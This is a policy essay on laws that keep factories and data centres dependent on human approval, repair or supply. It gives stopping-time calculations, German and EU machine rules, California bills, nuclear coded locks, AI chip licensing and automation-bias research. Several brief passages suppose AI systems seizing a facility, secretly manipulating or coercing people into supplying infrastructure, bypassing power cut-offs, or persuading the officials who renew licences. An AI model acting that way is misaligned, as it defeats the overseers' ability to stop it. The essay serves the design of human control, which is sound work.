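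The contract bars fully automated terminals and fully automated equipment, which it defines as machinery devoid of human interaction. Employers may still introduce semi-automated equipment, subject to terms on staffing. The definition is dependency-based in spirit because it concerns whether people take part in the work and sets no limit on what a crane can do. But "interaction" is vague. It could mean that a worker guides every lift, approves each one with a click, or starts the crane in the morning. In some of these cases, the crane would keep working if the worker left.

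By the union's account, some of the gantry cranes in Virginia's container yards lift and stack containers on their own, and a remote operator takes over only for the last few feet when the crane lowers a container onto a truck. These cranes are not devoid of human interaction, so the ban does not cover them. If the operators left, the cranes could still rearrange the stacks but could not load trucks, so the yard would fill up and the terminal would soon have to stop. A small human input can therefore be a real dependency if the whole operation needs it to continue. This dependency is also fragile, because if software could manage those last few feet, only the contract would prevent full automation of the cranes.

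The strike also illustrates the part of a dependency-based rule that concerns refusal. The dockworkers could walk out lawfully because their previous contract had just expired. Even then, President Biden could have asked a court to order them back for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act, but he chose not to. The ports depended on the dockworkers throughout, but the government partly controlled how far the dockworkers could use that dependence. The contract is also a private agreement about jobs, so the union can bargain the ban away in 2030 if its members prefer higher pay, whereas a statute would bind both sides.

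### A model dependency clause

A clause that required necessity, and filled in all five parts of the rule, might read as follows. The numbers are placeholders.

> 1. This section applies to any factory or data centre that can draw more than 50 megawatts of electricity.
> 2. The operator must keep the site dependent on at least one required human input.
> 3. A required human input is an approval, repair, supply or presence that meets all of these conditions:
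>    (a) only people licensed by the regulator may provide it;
>    (b) they may refuse to provide it for any reason without losing their pay, job or licence;
>    (c) if they all withhold it, the site's electricity use falls below a tenth of its usual level within 14 days; and
>    (d) no machine, stockpile or other person available to the operator can prevent that fall.
> 4. The operator must demonstrate conditions (c) and (d) to an inspector.

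The clause measures electricity because an inspector can read a meter without deciding what counts as a robot. Measuring electricity also gives "stop" a definite meaning, which matters for a data centre, where servers fail a few at a time. A person's presence counts only if the site would shut down without it, so employing a night watchman would not satisfy the clause.

#### Repairs, parts and the licence

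The example data centre seems to need staff to repair its robots, suppliers to deliver parts and officials to renew its licence, but none of these inputs satisfies the clause.

Take the staff first. Suppose that each of the 200 robots breaks down at random, on average once every 60 days, and that the site needs 50 working robots to keep up with server failures. If the staff walk out, the expected number of working robots after *t* days is

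200 × e^(−*t*/60).

About 158 robots would still be working after 14 days, and it would take about 83 days for the number to fall to 50. Broken servers would start to pile up only then, and most of the others would keep running for some time. The site depends on its mechanics, but its stopping time is several months. Stopping deliveries of parts would also take too long, because the operator has a 90-day stock.

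The licence comes closest. If officials refuse to renew it, and some mechanism cuts the power when it lapses, the site stops. But the licence lasts 30 days, so officials who change their minds the day after a renewal have to wait 29 days. To comply, the operator would need a licence that lasted no more than 14 days. Officials must also be free to refuse, so the licence fails condition (b) if the law obliges them to renew it whenever the paperwork is complete.

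The operator could therefore comply by accepting a 14-day licence and an automatic cut-off, then dismiss all 40 staff as soon as the robots could run without them. The clause would preserve a few officials' power to stop the site, but not the mechanics' power to do so. Legislators who wanted the mechanics to have that power too would have to explicitly require human repair and allow a much longer stopping time, perhaps six months. Mechanics could then stop the site only by withholding their work for that long.

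#### Better robots

The dependency clause resolves some cases that were difficult under the capability-based clause. The operator could split a repair among four narrow machines or send broken robots to another company's automated workshop, but neither would help the operator avoid the clause, because condition (d) covers any machine available to the operator. The inspector would not have to decide which group of robots to test.

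If the site relies on its 14-day licence, the software update that lets the robots repair one another does not affect compliance, and the operator can install it and keep all 200 robots. But if the law had allowed six months and the site had relied on its mechanics, the update would immediately put the site in breach. This would be true even if the mechanics went on doing every repair, because machines could now replace them. An inspector would have to find out what the robots were able to do, since the staff list and repair log would not show the breach.

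## How the two definitions relate and combine

The model dependency clause raises questions about capability only when a site relies on a physical dependency, meaning it needs people because no machine available to it can do the work. A mandated dependency comes from a rule or a lock, so it can remain even after machines can do everything.

### Physical and mandated dependency

Take one task that a facility needs, such as repairing its robots. Let *R* be the facility's reserve, the time it can keep running with the task undone. Let *A* be the time the facility would need to get a machine doing the task. *A* is zero if a machine on site can start at once, and infinite if the facility cannot obtain such a machine at all. The facility physically depends on people for the task exactly when

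*A* > *R*.

Suppose the example data centre can run for 69 days without robot repairs. If a manufacturer can deliver repair robots in 60 days, the site does not need its mechanics, even though it owns nothing that could replace them today. If delivery takes 80 days, the site does need them, because it would stop 11 days before the robots arrived. The result also depends on who else refuses to work. If people at the robot factory walk out along with the mechanics, the robots may never arrive.

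Latent capability usually makes *A* short, because a robot that lacks only repair software may just need to download it. But a capability that is latent because nobody has deployed it can take much longer to use. In the Planned Obsolescence example, where nobody has put AI in charge of power plants, building the robots might take years, and a power grid's reserves would run out far sooner.

A capability limit can therefore create physical dependency. If the law keeps every machine that can repair robots away from the site, *A* becomes infinite and people have to do the repairs. This works only if the law blocks every other way of getting the same result, including replacing broken robots with new ones.

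The reverse does not hold, because a site can depend on people even if its machines could do all the work. For example, the data centre depends on people to renew its licence if a switch cuts the power when the licence lapses. The switch works only while the site's machines cannot bypass it, and a robot that can rewire a power cabinet might be able to. A mandated dependency enforced by a lock such as this switch therefore still relies on a capability limit. That limit is much narrower, since the machines may be able to do everything except bypass the lock. Without a lock, the dependency lasts only as long as the operator obeys the rule.

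### Four kinds of facility

Capability-based and dependency-based laws would often reach the same result. Virginia's container terminals cannot run alone and depend on people, because their cranes still need remote operators to load trucks, so neither kind of law would need to restrict them. Both kinds would restrict a data centre with self-repairing robots, automated suppliers and no licence, because it can run alone and is independent. Self-sufficient AI would be the same case on the scale of a whole industry.

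The two definitions give different results for a data centre whose robots can do all the work but whose power goes off unless officials renew its licence every 14 days. The model capability clause would ban the robots because they can do all the work, while the model dependency clause would allow them because the data centre still depends on officials.

The two definitions also differ for a facility that needs people but can run for a long time without them. A nuclear plant that no robot can refuel physically depends on its refuelling crew, but may need them only every 18 to 24 months. A rule requiring the plant to stop within 14 days of losing its people would affect it, but a ban on robots that can refuel reactors would not.

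How long people can wait for this last kind of facility to stop determines whether it counts as dependent. A month might be acceptable to a government that wants to close a factory over unpaid fines, but far too long if an AI system had seized the factory and was using it to make weapons. A dependency-based law that sets no maximum stopping time would treat the two situations alike.

### Calculating the stopping time

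A facility's stopping time is the shortest reserve among the inputs that have no substitute:

*T* = min *R*ᵢ,

where *i* covers every human input that neither a machine nor another person can replace before the reserve *R*ᵢ runs out. An input with a timely substitute drops out of the calculation, however important it looks on the staff list.

Suppose everyone withdraws from the example data centre on day 0, just after officials have renewed its licence. The staff leave, the suppliers stop delivering, and the officials will not renew the licence again. If the licence is enforced, the site stops on day 30. The stock of parts lasts until day 90.

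The reserve for robot repair is the surplus of working robots. Suppose that 1% of the robots still working fail each day, and that the site needs 100 of its 200 to keep up with server failures. (The calculation for the model dependency clause assumed less reliable robots but a site that needed only 50.) The number still working falls to 100 when

200 × 0.99ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 days.

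This treats the site as stopped once the robots can no longer keep up, although some servers would run for a while longer.

The site therefore stops on day 30 if the licence is enforced. If enforcement fails, it stops on day 69, or on day 90 if the robots can repair one another. Whether the licence or the loss of robots stops the site first depends on the assumptions. If the site needed 150 working robots, for instance, it would fall short on day 29, just before the licence expired. An operator can also make a reserve last longer without better technology. With 1,000 robots instead of 200, the fleet would take 229 days to shrink to 100, and longer if the spare robots stayed in storage, where they would wear out more slowly.

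Hidden self-repair and hired contractors change the figures as follows.

| Input withheld | No substitute | Robots can repair robots | Contractors step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Day 30 | Day 30, unless robots bypass the cut-off | Day 30, unless contractors bypass the cut-off |
| Robot repair | Day 69 | No stop | No stop |
| Spare parts | Day 90 | Day 90, or later if robots salvage parts | No stop if contractors deliver parts |

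Even robots that were poor at repairs would make a difference. If they could fix three breakdowns in ten, the fleet would shrink by 0.7% a day instead of 1%, and it would take 99 days to fall to 100. By then the parts would have run out, so the mechanics' refusal would no longer determine when the site stopped. Yet each robot would probably be legal under the model capability clause.

If the robots could salvage a third of the parts they needed from dead servers, the 90-day stock of parts would last 135 days.

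Once the fleet is down to 100 working robots, only one fails each day, so a contractor could keep it at 100 indefinitely by repairing one robot a day. The site would still depend on people, but no longer on its own staff, so a strike by the staff would not stop it. Planned Obsolescence raises the possibility that AI systems might get outside help by manipulating or coercing people into providing infrastructure for them, perhaps in secret. A regulator that counted only a site's official suppliers could therefore expect the site to stop sooner than it would.

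### Capability as the trigger, human input as the condition

Legislators can combine the two definitions. A law could use capability to decide which facilities it covers and then require those facilities to keep a human input. For example, it could set a maximum stopping time, requiring every large site to stop within 14 days of people withdrawing. A site that would stop within a week because its robots are fragile would already comply, without a special licence. A site that could run for 69 days would have to accept an additional input, such as a 14-day licence with a cut-off.

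This arrangement would permit capable robots and leave many of the less automated sites unregulated. It would also cover the long-running reactor, which a test of robot skill would miss. However, a regulator would have to estimate physical stopping times and re-estimate them whenever the robots improved.

No existing law seems to do exactly this, but Germany's rules on driverless cars and the European Union's rules on autonomous machines have a similar structure. Under both, a machine that can operate by itself is subject to special rules, which require some form of human supervision. Both are meant to prevent accidents, so they are better evidence of how to write such a rule than of whether people could use it to stop a factory.

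### Germany's driverless cars

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving came into force on 28 July 2021 and allows driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021), by the German law firm Luther, explains that nobody has to drive such a vehicle, but a natural person (a human being, not a company or computer program) must act as its technical supervisor and be able to intervene in an emergency. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds that the law does not provide for remote driving. The technical supervisor is therefore not a remote driver.

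The trigger is what the vehicle can do. According to the Library of Congress (2021), it must be able to obey traffic rules by itself and have a system for avoiding accidents. Under the ministry's ordinance, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), a local authority may approve an operating area only if the vehicle can handle the driving there on its own, so the same car might qualify in a quiet suburb and fail in a city centre. A law on autonomous industry could likewise test robots at the site where they will work.

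The ordinance sets detailed conditions for the human input. The technical supervisor needs an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence, and can have no more than three penalty points. Each day before the vehicle starts work, its keeper (the person or company that operates it) must arrange a check by qualified people that begins with a test drive and covers the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors. A full inspection is also required every 90 days.

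#### What happens if the supervisor leaves

The supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. This is an intervention requirement, since the car does not need the supervisor to do anything during ordinary driving. If the supervisor left the room while the data link still worked, a car on a clear road would probably keep driving.

The supervisor becomes necessary once the car has stopped. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into what the law calls a minimal-risk state. The definition that a committee recommended to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, describes this as stopping in the safest place possible. Under the ordinance, the supervisor must then investigate why the car stopped before allowing it to move on. If a defect caused the stop, a person must take over the driving until the defect is fixed.

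This can be a mandated dependency on top of latent capability. A car may be perfectly able to steer around a delivery van that blocks its lane, but if doing so would break a rule, the car has to wait for a person. An unsupervised fleet would therefore stop gradually. If each car met such an obstacle once every two days on average, about half the fleet would be stationary after a day and a half. (The interval is invented, and a fleet on simple routes might run much longer.)

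The daily check gives a shorter stopping time in theory. If every qualified person refused to do the check, a law-abiding keeper would have to leave the cars parked the next morning. But the ordinance places this duty on the keeper, and an unchecked car could presumably still drive. The authority must revoke the permit for the operating area if it learns that the keeper no longer has suitable staff or that nobody can reliably deactivate the vehicle. Until then, the dependency relies on the keeper's honesty.

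The keeper also chooses the technical supervisor and may do the job personally if qualified. The keeper could therefore replace a supervisor who refused to cooperate. This arrangement is reasonable for road safety, because the keeper normally wants to avoid crashes too. It would be a weakness in a law meant to let people stop an operator that wanted to continue.

In its 2026 position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, Germany's digital industry association Bitkom asks for technical supervision that is practical as fleets grow. One obvious way would be to give each supervisor more vehicles. The law would still require a person, but that person would have less time for each vehicle.

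#### Dormant driving functions

The ordinance covers latent capability, meaning automated or autonomous driving functions that are built into a car but remain inactive until someone switches them on after the sale. The keeper may not activate these functions without approval from the Federal Motor Transport Authority. The authority must also consent to other changes to an approved driverless car before anyone uses them.

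Legislators could apply the same approval rule to repair software for industrial robots, but the rule would be harder to enforce for robots than for cars. A car's maker usually controls its driving software, while a robot's owner might get a repair program from anyone.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine. It will apply from 20 January 2027. The example data centre's mobile repair robots would probably fall under its rules on "autonomous mobile machinery". The term means mobile machinery with an autonomous mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions within its working area "without permanent interaction of an operator".

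This definition is based on capability, but Mahler (2024) notes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that it concerns only safety functions. A simple cart that reliably avoids pedestrians could qualify, and whether a robot can repair another robot makes no difference. A stationary robot arm falls outside the definition because it is not mobile machinery, even if it does more skilled work than the cart.

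#### A supervisory function without a supervisor

Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a human supervisor receive information and alerts from a distance, and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. If the function is not active, the machine must be unable to operate.

This comes closer to necessity than anything in the German ordinance, because the manufacturer has to build the restriction into the machine. But the function that must be active is technical. The regulation describes the supervision as "non permanent", and a console left switched on in an empty room might be enough to keep the robots working. Mahler observes that the regulation leaves the staffing of the supervisory function to other rules, technical standards or even the user instructions.

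The European Union is stricter with machines that have drivers. A self-propelled machine with a ride-on driver may move only if the driver is at the controls. If the driver walks beside the machine, it may move only while the driver keeps operating the control. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. The requirement for a human therefore loosens once a machine can handle its own safety, as it does under the ship and reactor rules.

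Legislators could adapt the validation signal to autonomous machines by requiring them to stop unless a licensed person had confirmed their operation within, say, the past day. A signal sent automatically by the console would not count. This would make the supervisory function a required human input, but operators would have an incentive to automate the confirmation.

#### Machines that learn

The regulation also limits machines that have "self-evolving behaviour" (most likely because they use machine learning) and can operate with some autonomy. The control system must not cause such a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. A robot sold to replace servers therefore could not start repairing other robots just because it had learned how.

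This rule is, in effect, an attempt to keep a latent capability unused. Its strength depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. "Replacing failed servers" would exclude robot repair, while "maintaining equipment in data centres" would probably include it. A related difficulty, Mahler writes, is that users often decide what a robot does and where, and their wishes change. A new arm or a software update may also require a broader definition of the task. He expects technical standards to determine how broadly manufacturers may define it.

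Two parts of the regulation's definition of machinery would help with problems in the model capability clause. Several machines count as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole, so four narrow robots that together complete a repair might count as a single machine. The definition also includes a machine that lacks only the software for its manufacturer's intended application, so leaving out that software does not take a robot outside the law.

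A repair program from another company is harder to cover, because the robot's manufacturer may not have foreseen it. An unplanned change counts as a "substantial modification" only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and also requires new guards or certain other protective measures. Software that let robots repair one another might meet neither condition, because it could remove the site's need for mechanics without making the robots more likely to injure someone. A law on autonomous industry would have to add that change to its list of modifications that need approval.

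#### The 2026 amendment

The EU has already amended the regulation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July 2026 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not change the regulation's January 2027 starting date.

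The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and Mahler, writing before the amendment, expected this to apply to certain safety components that use machine learning. He also looked to the Act, among other sources, for rules on how operators staff the supervisory function. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that machinery will have no equivalent AI-specific obligations until the Commission acts. EUROGIP emphasises that the general safety requirements still apply and that manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime. Those standards may lead some manufacturers to design for an attentive human supervisor, but whether the law will require one depends largely on what the Commission writes.

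## Human authorization as the required input

The example data centre could satisfy the model dependency clause with only a 14-day licence and an automatic cut-off, so a law with this clause would rely heavily on a human signature.

Legislators can require human authorisation in several forms. A person might have to approve each action before a machine takes it, or renew a general permission at regular intervals. Or the machine might act freely while a person holds a standing veto, as Germany's technical supervisor does. These forms differ mainly in what happens when nobody does anything. If every action needs approval, the machine doesn't take the next one. If a general permission needs renewal, the machine operates until the permission expires. Under a veto the machine keeps operating, so a veto is an intervention requirement and creates no dependency.

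Approving every action takes far more work than renewing a 14-day licence, which needs about 26 decisions a year. Suppose each of the data centre's 200 robots starts a new job every ten minutes. That makes 1,200 jobs an hour, and if a person needs 30 seconds to consider each one, ten people have to be approving jobs around the clock. Covering those shifts would take about 42 full-time employees, two more than the site's entire staff.

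Withholding approval for each action also might not stop the site. If the approvers walked out, the robots would finish their current jobs and wait, but the servers would keep running until too many had broken. A lapsed licence, by contrast, would cut the servers' power.

A statute can make authorisation a duty of the operator, or it can require a device that blocks operation when authorisation is missing. Two recent California bills took the first approach. The coded locks on American nuclear weapons and the proposed licences for AI chips take the second.

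### California's approval bills

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025. An early draft, included with the later text in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), declared an intention to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. By July 2025 the bill allowed both, as long as a person monitored the system in real time and approved "any plan or action" before execution. It applied to state agencies responsible for infrastructure such as dams, energy and water systems, so the owner of a private data centre would not have needed human approval.

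The July version had a large exception. If an agency's oversight personnel decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation, the agency would instead review the system's actions periodically. The agency would choose those personnel from its own employees and could choose just one, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 833* (2025). An earlier draft had exempted only existing systems that a sudden pause would destabilise. The July wording also covered new systems, and it would have applied most naturally to the fastest ones, which waiting for a person would disrupt most. Unlike periodic renewal, periodic review looks back at actions the system has already taken, and the system keeps running if nobody does the review.

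The bill did not define "action", so an agency could have sought approval for each valve movement or for a single plan covering the next month. The IMO code similarly lets a ship's master approve a long voyage at once. The bill also did not protect an employee who refused to give approval.

The California Senate passed SB 833 37–0 in June 2025, and an Assembly committee approved it 15–0 in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). Industry opponents had mainly objected to a scheme for reporting AI incidents, which McNerney agreed to remove. The bill then stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. The committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026). RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026), an update from an association of rural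 counties, describes bills held that day as "effectively dead" for the session.

McNerney had already tried again with SB 1011, a bill about electricity and gas, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. The bill would have required the state's utilities commission to set standards for human approval of AI. One version, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), also said that an approver needs relevant expertise, enough time and information to evaluate the AI's output, authority to reject it "without adverse consequence to the reviewer", and freedom from targets or workflows that make rejection impractical. These conditions come close to the freedom to refuse in the model dependency clause.

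An amendment of 18 May 2026 appears to have deleted the list. The remaining duty was to employ enough people for "meaningful" review, with the commission deciding how many. McNerney moved the bill to the inactive file ten days later.

Opponents of SB 1011 also objected to its definition of AI. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), complained that the bill's description of an AI model would probably cover power plant controls and outage management systems that utilities have used for decades. The bill defined AI by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. A law that requires approval for a machine's actions still has to define which machines it covers, and California's drafters used a capability-based definition without a threshold.

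### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The people who have the weapon cannot arm it without the code. By 1960 the United States had stationed large numbers of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on aircraft and missiles that allied forces operated. Members of Congress who visited the bases worried that an ally, a terrorist or a rogue officer might use one without the president's approval. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO countries. The Air Force later put similar controls on its own bombers and land-based missiles. The Navy long resisted them for submarines, which might be unable to receive a code during a war.

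The locks separate possession from authority, as a licence for autonomous industry would. An operator would own the data centre and control everything in it, but still need authorization that only an official could provide.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros and kept them there until 1977. By his account, commanders worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. The Air Force has since told Congress that it never used such a code. If Blair was right, the locks were in place for years without making the crews depend on anyone in Washington, and an inspection of the hardware alone would not have revealed this.

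The comparison with industry is imperfect because a nuclear weapon ideally goes unused, so a lock that blocks it by default causes almost no disruption from day to day. A data centre earns money every hour, and a late renewal would immediately lose its owner money. Owners would therefore have a stronger and more constant reason than the Air Force to want an approval that nobody could forget or refuse.

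### Licences for AI chips

Several researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their licence. The usual name is offline licensing, because the chip checks the licence itself and does not need a live connection to a regulator. An early version, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would have used firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. It estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they had certain fairly common security features. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would build the check into the circuits of new chips, which he considers much more secure. His design works as follows:

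1. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as routing data.
2. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and will not perform its operation.
3. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
4. The authoriser uses a secret key to create a licence that is valid only for that number, and sends it back.
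5. The block checks the licence with a public key wired into its circuits. If the licence is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts until a new licence arrives.

Petrie compares this to a dead man's switch. A regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, shielded or in an unknown place, but it can stop sending licences. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion transistors.

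An allowance counted in operations does not give a fixed stopping time. If it lasts 14 days at full speed, it lasts 28 days at half speed. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, describes licences with both a budget and an expiry date. The expiry date would set a latest stopping time, however slowly the operator ran the chips. The paper also separates the slow decision to grant a licence from the fast check on the chip, so no computation has to wait for a regulator.

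#### Who signs

Petrie's design does not specify who authorises the chips, though he mentions national regulators and the parties to an international agreement. *Resourced Authority* treats this question as central, because whoever holds the signing key governs the chips. The key holder could be a regulator, or a group of representatives, a set number of whom must sign.

The number of signatures required affects both how reliably the site stops when it should and how often it shuts by accident. Suppose five officials share the authority for the example data centre, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing when the site ought to stop. If all five must sign, the site stops 97% of the time. If any three signatures are enough, it stops only 50% of the time. But officials also miss deadlines. If each has a 1% chance of failing to sign by mistake each time a signature is due, the five-signature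 rule would shut the site by accident in about 73% of years, compared with roughly one year in 4,000 under the three-signature rule. Officials who had read the same briefing would also tend to agree, so requiring all five signatures would protect people less than the first calculation suggests.

A valid signature does not show that a person approved the request. A regulator could set its computers to sign every request from a company that had paid its fees, and the chips would still work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing "a controllable pause button" and says that chips might request renewals either digitally or through "human-mediated workflows". Only the human-mediated version clearly requires a person. Because cryptography cannot ensure that a person decides whether to issue each signature, a statute would have to require it.

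#### What remains unproven

Nobody seems to have built such a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses Petrie's blocks under on-chip metering. It says that on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites an assessment that noted there were no working prototypes. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw on a workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They say that licensing and related mechanisms need robust protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments. They also want more work on protecting chip owners' data and trade secrets, and on the mechanisms' cost, effect on operations and time to deploy at scale.

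A law that relied on chip licences would also leave much of today's computing power uncovered at first. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that data-centre chips already in circulation will keep working for a substantial period, even if every new chip has governance features.

Autonomous industry may not need chip licences at first. Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern computing, and proposes his blocks largely because companies and governments put powerful chips in places with little oversight. For a known site that officials can visit, a guarded switch on the power supply might be enough. Chip licences would matter more for robot fleets, which move around, provided the robots' own chips were licensed too.

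### How well people approve

An approval requirement achieves little if the approver agrees to everything. Automation bias is people's tendency to go along with an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

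Professionals do better, but they still make many more errors when an AI's suggestion is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly.

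People can trust a machine even after watching it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

These experiments were short, and none involved a factory worker who knew the plant's machines. They are still relevant to human approval of each action, because a supervisor whose robot is right 99 times in 100 has much the same reason to stop checking.

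In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the online digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Htin argues that lawmakers have ignored this evidence. His examples include SB 833 and the EU's AI Act. He writes that such laws require human oversight but only assume, rather than ensure, that the overseer has the attention and technical understanding to monitor a system that may outperform people. Attention also fades during long, passive watching. Htin cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. An approver may thus take the blame for a system that she had little chance of correcting.

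Htin would require companies to design the approver's job around human limits. A judge, for example, might have to write down her reasoning before seeing an algorithm's risk score. Operators would also train for the ways their system fails. These ideas are sensible but take time. If carefully approving a robot's job took five minutes instead of 30 seconds, the example data centre would need about 420 approvers.

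In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies ask of them. He also argued that requiring human oversight can do harm, because the promise of it makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms and shifts responsibility onto the people who operate them. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

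Green wrote about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, so his findings may not fully apply to power plants and factories. His concern about legitimacy probably still applies. The public might accept an automated power plant because an engineer approves its decisions, even if the engineer has never rejected one.

### Renewal without constant attention

This evidence counts most heavily against requiring approval for each action. A renewal that fails closed, meaning that operation stops unless someone acts, does not depend on anyone catching a mistake as it happens. Officials who sign every 14 days could pay little attention for years and still be able to stop the site by withholding the next signature once an inspector or a newspaper reported a problem. A careless renewal also lasts only 14 days, whereas a harmful action approved carelessly may be impossible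 to undo.

This reply addresses shutdown leverage well, but not harm that happens before the licence runs out. Reducing that harm would call for a shorter licence, or for approval of the particular actions that worried people most.

Renewal can become a habit too. After eight years, an official would have signed more than 200 times. If the site's own AI wrote the report he read before signing, automation bias would return. An AI system might also try to persuade him.

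Refusing to renew the licence is also a drastic step. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that shutting down a whole chip disrupts the other work that shares the system. Officials would hesitate to refuse if their only choices were full operation and none. They might be more willing if they could renew the licence for only half the chips. A law could also require them to let the licence lapse for an hour once a year, at a time the operator had prepared for, so that a lapse would have been tried before the first real refusal.

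## Maintenance and supply as the required input

Officials can stop a data centre within days by refusing to renew its licence, but only if nobody has bypassed the cut-off that enforces it. Withholding repairs or parts can still stop the site after a bypass, because it can't keep running once all its cooling pumps have broken, whatever its software permits.

It acts much more slowly, however, because people who withhold replacement chips have to wait for the old ones to fail. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the lifetime of a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI systems) at about five to seven years. Suppose every chip lasts exactly six years and a data centre's chips are of evenly spread ages. Once deliveries stop, a sixth of the original chips fail each year, so half still work after three years. If electricity use falls in step, it takes almost five and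 a half years to drop below a tenth of its original level, the point at which a site counts as stopped under the model dependency clause.

The need for maintenance and supply can also weaken without anyone breaking a rule. An operator can stockpile parts, which it cannot do with licences that expire. It can also use fewer parts, find another supplier or buy a machine that makes them.

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to survive without people, including self-repair, spare parts supply and replacement of worn-out hardware. The list is useful for identifying which needs a law might preserve. Yamakawa notes that people might deliberately delay these technologies to keep their leverage, but warns that this could entrench a conflict with any AI meant to maintain its own existence. Yamakawa also suggests that full self-sufficiency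 could take more than a century at current levels of technology. This estimate is weak evidence against Cotra's ten-year forecast because it relies on difficulty ratings generated by language models.

### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

Nobody seems to have deliberately built a factory to depend on people and then measured how well the dependency held. Biologists have done this with bacteria. They make engineered microbes need a nutrient that only people supply, so that the microbes die if they escape the laboratory.

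Older designs had two main weaknesses. *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* explains that bacteria that needed a natural nutrient could get it from their surroundings or from neighbouring microbes. Other bacteria carried a "kill switch", a toxin that the cell released under the wrong conditions, but a mutation that disabled the toxin could leave a healthier cell whose descendants would take over.

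*Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design* (Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues, 2015) describes *E. coli* bacteria engineered to need bipA, a synthetic amino acid. Cells normally build proteins from 20 natural amino acids. The team started with a strain in which UAG, a three-letter sequence in the genetic code, no longer marked the end of a protein. They reassigned UAG to bipA and inserted it into the genes for enzymes that the cell needs to survive. They also used a computer model to redesign the core of each enzyme so that it would fold properly around bipA but become unstable around a natural amino acid. Without bipA, the cell cannot make enough working copies of these enzymes to grow.

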